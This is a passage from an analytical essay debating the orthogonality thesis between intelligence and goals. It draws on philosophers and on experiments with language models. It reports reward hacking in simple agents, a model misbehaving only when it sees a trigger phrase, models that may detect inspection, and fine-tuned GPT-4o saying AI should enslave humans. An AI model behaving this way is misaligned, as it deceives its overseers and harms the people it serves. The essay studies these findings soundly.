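The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to expect the pattern Aaronson describes. As Dung reports, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung answers that the ability to reason morally is not a goal. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but Railton could still be right that intelligence and moral sensitivity usually develop together.

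In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. He argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would know a great deal of mathematics, which is learned by reasoning rather than through the senses, and he sees no reason it couldn't discover moral truths the same way. He agrees that we can imagine a brilliant machine that values only paperclips, but points out that we can also imagine one that rejects evolution, which we don't expect a good general reasoner to do. He gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%.

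The comparison with mathematics makes it more plausible that a superintelligence would know what is right, but doesn't explain why it would care. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational agent would care, because it would see that happiness is more worth pursuing than paperclips. Miles would say the machine can see this and still want paperclips.

Häggström says the moral realist would have to establish that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever learns them is compelled to act on them. The last claim is a strong form of moral internalism. The usual form holds only that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Häggström calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of them, but concedes that if they are all true, most of his defence of goal preservation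 fails and the paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal. He credits Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that reflection leads minds to one of several possible final goals.

Both views are common among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its denial. The figures for realism and internalism alone would allow anything from roughly 7% to 41% of them to hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share holding both is probably below the 27% expected if the views were unrelated.

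The usual form of internalism isn't enough for the argument, because a stamp collector that felt slightly reluctant to kill people would still do it if it wanted stamps more. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Sekatskaya adds that an agent can recognise an obligation without being compelled to fulfil it. She concludes that moral realism would give us "a decent chance" of sharing values with AI, but no certainty.

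Dung argues that even strong internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments always motivate, would not prevent the catastrophe. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but have no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, because she uses "ought" without really meaning it or lacks the moral concept. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgment, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

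A critic could reply that this machine would then lack some moral knowledge, and that a superintelligence shouldn't lack any. Bostrom had already argued that even if anyone who fully grasps the moral facts is motivated by them, an agent could be superb at planning and prediction while lacking some faculty needed to grasp those facts. The critic may refuse to call such a machine a superintelligence, but Miles's answer about the word "intelligent" applies here too. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it surpassed us only in some strategically important domains, and ethics need not be one of them.

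### If the machine decides to kill us

Some viewers guessed that if a superintelligence decides to kill us all, killing us must be the right thing to do. Miles answers that its decision would be no evidence about morality and would just mean that we had made a terrible mistake. He is right about the stamp collector, which would kill people to get more stamps.

But if the moral realist's three claims were all true, a superintelligence's decisions would be good evidence of what is right, and Häggström points out that objective morality might not favour human survival. He cites a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering. If that theory is true, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it can into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.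 Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all the other galaxies within reach are used to maximise pleasure, while humans and animals keep the Milky Way.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us would be objectively good, we shouldn't try to avoid it, and Dung says we probably ought not to resist. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that view.

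Even someone who would accept a moral machine's decision that humans should go extinct would need to know whether the machine was acting on morality. A stamp-collecting AI with a perfect understanding of ethics could make a moral case for our extinction if that would get it more stamps. Its intelligence would make the case more persuasive, but would give us no reason to think it was acting on morality.

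## What the thesis says about AI systems people build

Most of Miles's video argues that a mind like the stamp collector is possible. At the end he goes much further, and says that knowing an agent's level of intelligence "doesn't tell you anything about its goals". People discussing the orthogonality thesis often run together three different claims:

- A highly intelligent agent with a goal such as collecting stamps could exist.
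- Building that agent would be no harder than building an equally intelligent one with a different goal.
- An agent's intelligence is no evidence about what its goals are.

Bad goals can be possible in an AI system without being likely. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 AI systems and half of them are highly capable.

| | Goals people would welcome | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 45 | 5 |
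| Less capable | 15 | 35 |

Every combination exists, so the orthogonality thesis holds. But 90% of the highly capable systems have welcome goals, compared with 30% of the others, and the correlation between capability and welcome goals is about 0.61. Someone who knew only that a system was highly capable could reasonably expect its goals to be welcome. If we swap the two column headings, only 10% of the highly capable systems have welcome goals, and the thesis still holds. Bostrom's claim that the combinations are possible is compatible with both tables, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the truth.

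The name of the thesis makes these claims easy to confuse, because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong also restates his claim about which agents can exist as the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals, which readers can easily take as a claim about what to expect. In a small online poll of people in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply at most an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that even people who know the thesis disagree about what it means.

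Miles has defended the stronger reading. In an online comment, he said the space of possible goals is enormous and the part we would like is tiny, and asked why we should expect to hit that part without a specific reason to think we will. But nobody picks an AI's goals at random, so the number of possible goals doesn't give us a probability until someone says how AI development selects among them. In an example credited to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, engineers could in principle build cars to pursue any goal, but this tells us next to nothing about the cars on the road. AI developers do not want to die, which is a specific reason to expect them to aim for the tiny part of the space, though it doesn't show that they can hit it.

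Defenders reply that the thesis was never meant to show this by itself. Yudkowsky combines it with the prospect of rapid gains in capability and with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. He also gives further reasons to think the problem is hard to solve. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, but those who make it concede that the case for danger depends on the other premises.

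### Whether strange goals are harder to build

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form, which is close to Bostrom's thesis, from a strong form. The strong form holds that an agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond computing how to achieve that goal. The main argument for it is a thought experiment in which an alien pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

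This shows that planning to make paperclips is no harder when they are the final goal than when they are a means to something else, but not that a training process is as likely to produce one goal as another. *Orthogonality Thesis* says that its claim is meant to be true in practice, not by definition, and that the claim would be in doubt if keeping a strange goal involved special difficulties.

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that the strong form is false. If it were true, she thinks, the length of an agent's program would be roughly the length of the part that makes it intelligent, plus the length of the description of its goal, plus a constant. She doubts that agents can be separated so neatly into these two parts. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents' goals converge as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's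 goals but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

One of her reasons is that weak agents can't keep their preferences consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. A very intelligent agent would tend to get rid of such preferences, so its values would differ systematically from those of a less intelligent one.

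Taylor's argument from changing concepts bears more directly on the stamp collector. A goal has to refer to something in the agent's model of the world, and intelligent agents revise their models. She thinks "paperclip" is a natural category at roughly human intelligence but becomes less natural as an agent's understanding of physics improves. A stamp collector that came to describe the world as quantum fields would need a rule for which arrangements of those fields count as stamps. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new concepts.

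She also argues that behaviour alone doesn't determine where an agent's beliefs stop and its values begin. Yudkowsky's model agent scores an action by multiplying probabilities by utilities and adding up the products. If we double the agent's probability for every possible world in which some statement is true, and halve the utilities in those worlds, the products stay the same. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't change which action scores highest. So two agents with different beliefs and different values can make the same choices. Taylor concludes that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too, though she considers this a weaker argument than the one about consistency. The program's designer would presumably still know which numbers were meant as utilities.

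If Taylor is right, Miles's closing claim is false, because we can infer something about an agent's goals from its intelligence. That may not be reassuring, since she says her view doesn't make superintelligences morally good, and a machine that revised its concept of a stamp might have no more use for people than before. Wei Dai replied that if superintelligences end up with different values and only some of those values match ours, aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off" from full convergence, but she admits it's unclear what question she is answering with that number.

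Two other posts dispute the strong form on practical grounds. *Orthogonality is Expensive* argues that full generality is too inefficient to be practical, so real designs give up some of it to perform particular tasks more efficiently. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, accepts that strange goals are logically possible but argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to value intelligence and keep their options open. It predicts that if goals converge on anything, it will be intelligence itself, not human morality, which is no more reassuring than Taylor's prediction.

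### Understanding what people meant

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives another reason to expect a very intelligent machine to behave well, which is that it would understand what its makers wanted. He describes as "self-refuting" the scenarios in which a machine floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or turns us all into paperclips. He says they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge of everything without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would misunderstand an instruction. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a system that pursues paperclips and ignores everything else "artificially stupid", much as Miles's viewers called the stamp collector an idiot.

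Pinker accepts most of the orthogonality thesis in the same article. He says that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses this against people who expect a clever robot to want power, a drive he thinks humans have because they evolved by natural selection. By the same reasoning, intelligence wouldn't give the dam controller a desire to spare the town. Pinker also says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence. That may be so, but the dam controller has no conflict to resolve unless somebody has given it a second goal.

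Miles replied to Pinker in a 2019 video, *A Response to Steven Pinker on AI*. He argues that the machine need not misunderstand its designers, because it can know exactly what they meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. People do something similar when they use contraception. They know why sex evolved, but knowing this gives them no reason to have more children.

If a machine's goal is to do what people mean, it would serve them better as it became more intelligent. With that goal, the dam controller would ask about the town. So the dispute is about whether developers can give a machine such a goal and check that they have succeeded. Pinker's argument is stronger on this question. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he points out that industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the early twentieth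 century, because societies learned from accidents and demanded safer designs. That is a good reason to think engineers will test their machines, but a weaker reason to trust the tests, because a machine that understands people well, unlike a bridge, might be able to detect when it is being inspected.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a deeper objection to the thesis. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and common sense, and that it isn't clear anyone could separate them. Pinker and Mitchell often agree about AI risk, but Pinker thinks that human reasoning and human drives merely happen to come together. Mitchell's evidence is about humans, and language models now provide a second case.

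### What language models learn

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in billions of texts that people wrote. Its developers then train it with human feedback on its answers. They don't program its knowledge and goals separately. Francis Heylighen concludes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to such systems, because they absorb their authors' values along with their knowledge.

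His example is a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". It will pick something like "morally wrong", because people usually write that. He then imagines a brilliant model asked to design a system to maximise paperclip production. He argues that even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, it would never propose using people, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. It selects each step for how sensible it is in context as well as for how many paperclips it leads to.

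This is a reasonable description of how chatbots usually answer. But Heylighen underestimates the wickedness in human writing. He thinks the training texts are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, yet crime novels are full of them. A model that predicts such novels well has learned to write convincingly as a murderer, and it can use the same knowledge whether it is writing as a murderer or as the usual chatbot.

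Heylighen also argues that a machine with one overriding goal would be hopelessly slow. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces 30^60 possible games, or about 4 × 10^88. A 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10^2000 forms. No computer can check them all, so Heylighen concludes that an intelligent system needs values to tell it what is relevant. The same problem rules out the stamp collector as Miles describes it, but not single-minded machines in general. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had only one aim in chess, to win, and it learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself. The real world is far messier than chess, but the example shows that a system can learn what is relevant to a goal without learning human values.

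Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more careful case. He does not deny that badly misaligned machines are possible, but he argues that a catastrophe would require machines that care remarkably little about human beings, and that small flaws would not produce such machines. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Similarly, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

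Developers' mistakes do produce odd goals. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he notes that many of these examples come from very simple systems. A language model, by contrast, can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests is a mistake.

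To illustrate the difference, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying the point was to save lives and reduce suffering.

The conversation shows that the model can infer a decent goal from a badly worded one, as Pinker expected of an intelligent machine. It is weaker evidence that the model cares, because the stamp collector would have given the same answer if that helped it get stamps. Thorstad could fairly respond that there is no sign that GPT-4o has a hidden goal like the stamp collector's, and that a model trained to give considerate answers has acquired at least a disposition to give them. Experiments can test how firm that disposition is.

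### Changing a model's values

Jan Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model further training) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

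On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions, and neither did a version fine-tuned on secure code. Another control was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user requested the code for a computer security class. That model stayed well behaved, so the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

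Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present. This result supports Miles more than any other part of the experiment, because the same model, with the same knowledge of right and wrong, behaved well or badly depending on a short piece of text. Its knowledge alone therefore can't explain why it behaved well before the fine-tuning.

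But the experiment also supports Taylor, Heylighen and Mitchell. If a model's goals were separate from its skills, training it to write bad code would give it a bad coding habit without changing its opinion of humanity. Instead, the narrow training changed much of its behaviour, as though the model had learned what sort of character it was. Both sides can cite the result because they are making different claims. It shows that a capable model can have bad values, which is close to Bostrom's thesis, and that its values and skills are not independent parts, as his critics argue. It doesn't show that anyone has built a stamp collector, since the model still answered normally most of the time and showed no sign of working steadily towards one aim.

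These links between behaviours may even be useful. If bad behaviour spreads from one area to others, good behaviour might too, and developers wouldn't have to train every virtue separately. But a mistake in one part of the training could also damage behaviour in areas nobody thought to check.

### Whether values change as models improve

None of this shows how a model's values change as it becomes more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They fitted a utility function, like the *U* in Yudkowsky's penicillin example, to each model's choices. More capable models made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking better, and their rankings were more alike than those of weaker models.

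Taken at face value, this counts against Miles's closing claim. Someone who knew only that a model was highly capable could make a better guess about its preferences. This also fits Taylor's prediction that smarter agents will be more consistent. But the models learned from much of the same text, and their developers trained them in similar ways, so capability may not be why their values are similar. A clean test would need equally capable models trained on very different material.

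Not all of the shared values were good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. No developer would have chosen that ratio, and a model asked about it directly would probably reject it. If the finding is sound, models can become more alike without becoming more moral, much as in the version of the table with its headings swapped.

There is reason to doubt this evidence. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how researchers present a question can alter the preferences a model expresses. A forced choice between two groups of people also prevents a model from answering that their lives are worth the same. The greater consistency of larger models is harder to dismiss, because pure noise would not produce a coherent ranking. But answering survey questions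 consistently does not show that a model has a terminal goal, and evidence about what models do when they act on their own would be more informative than another questionnaire.
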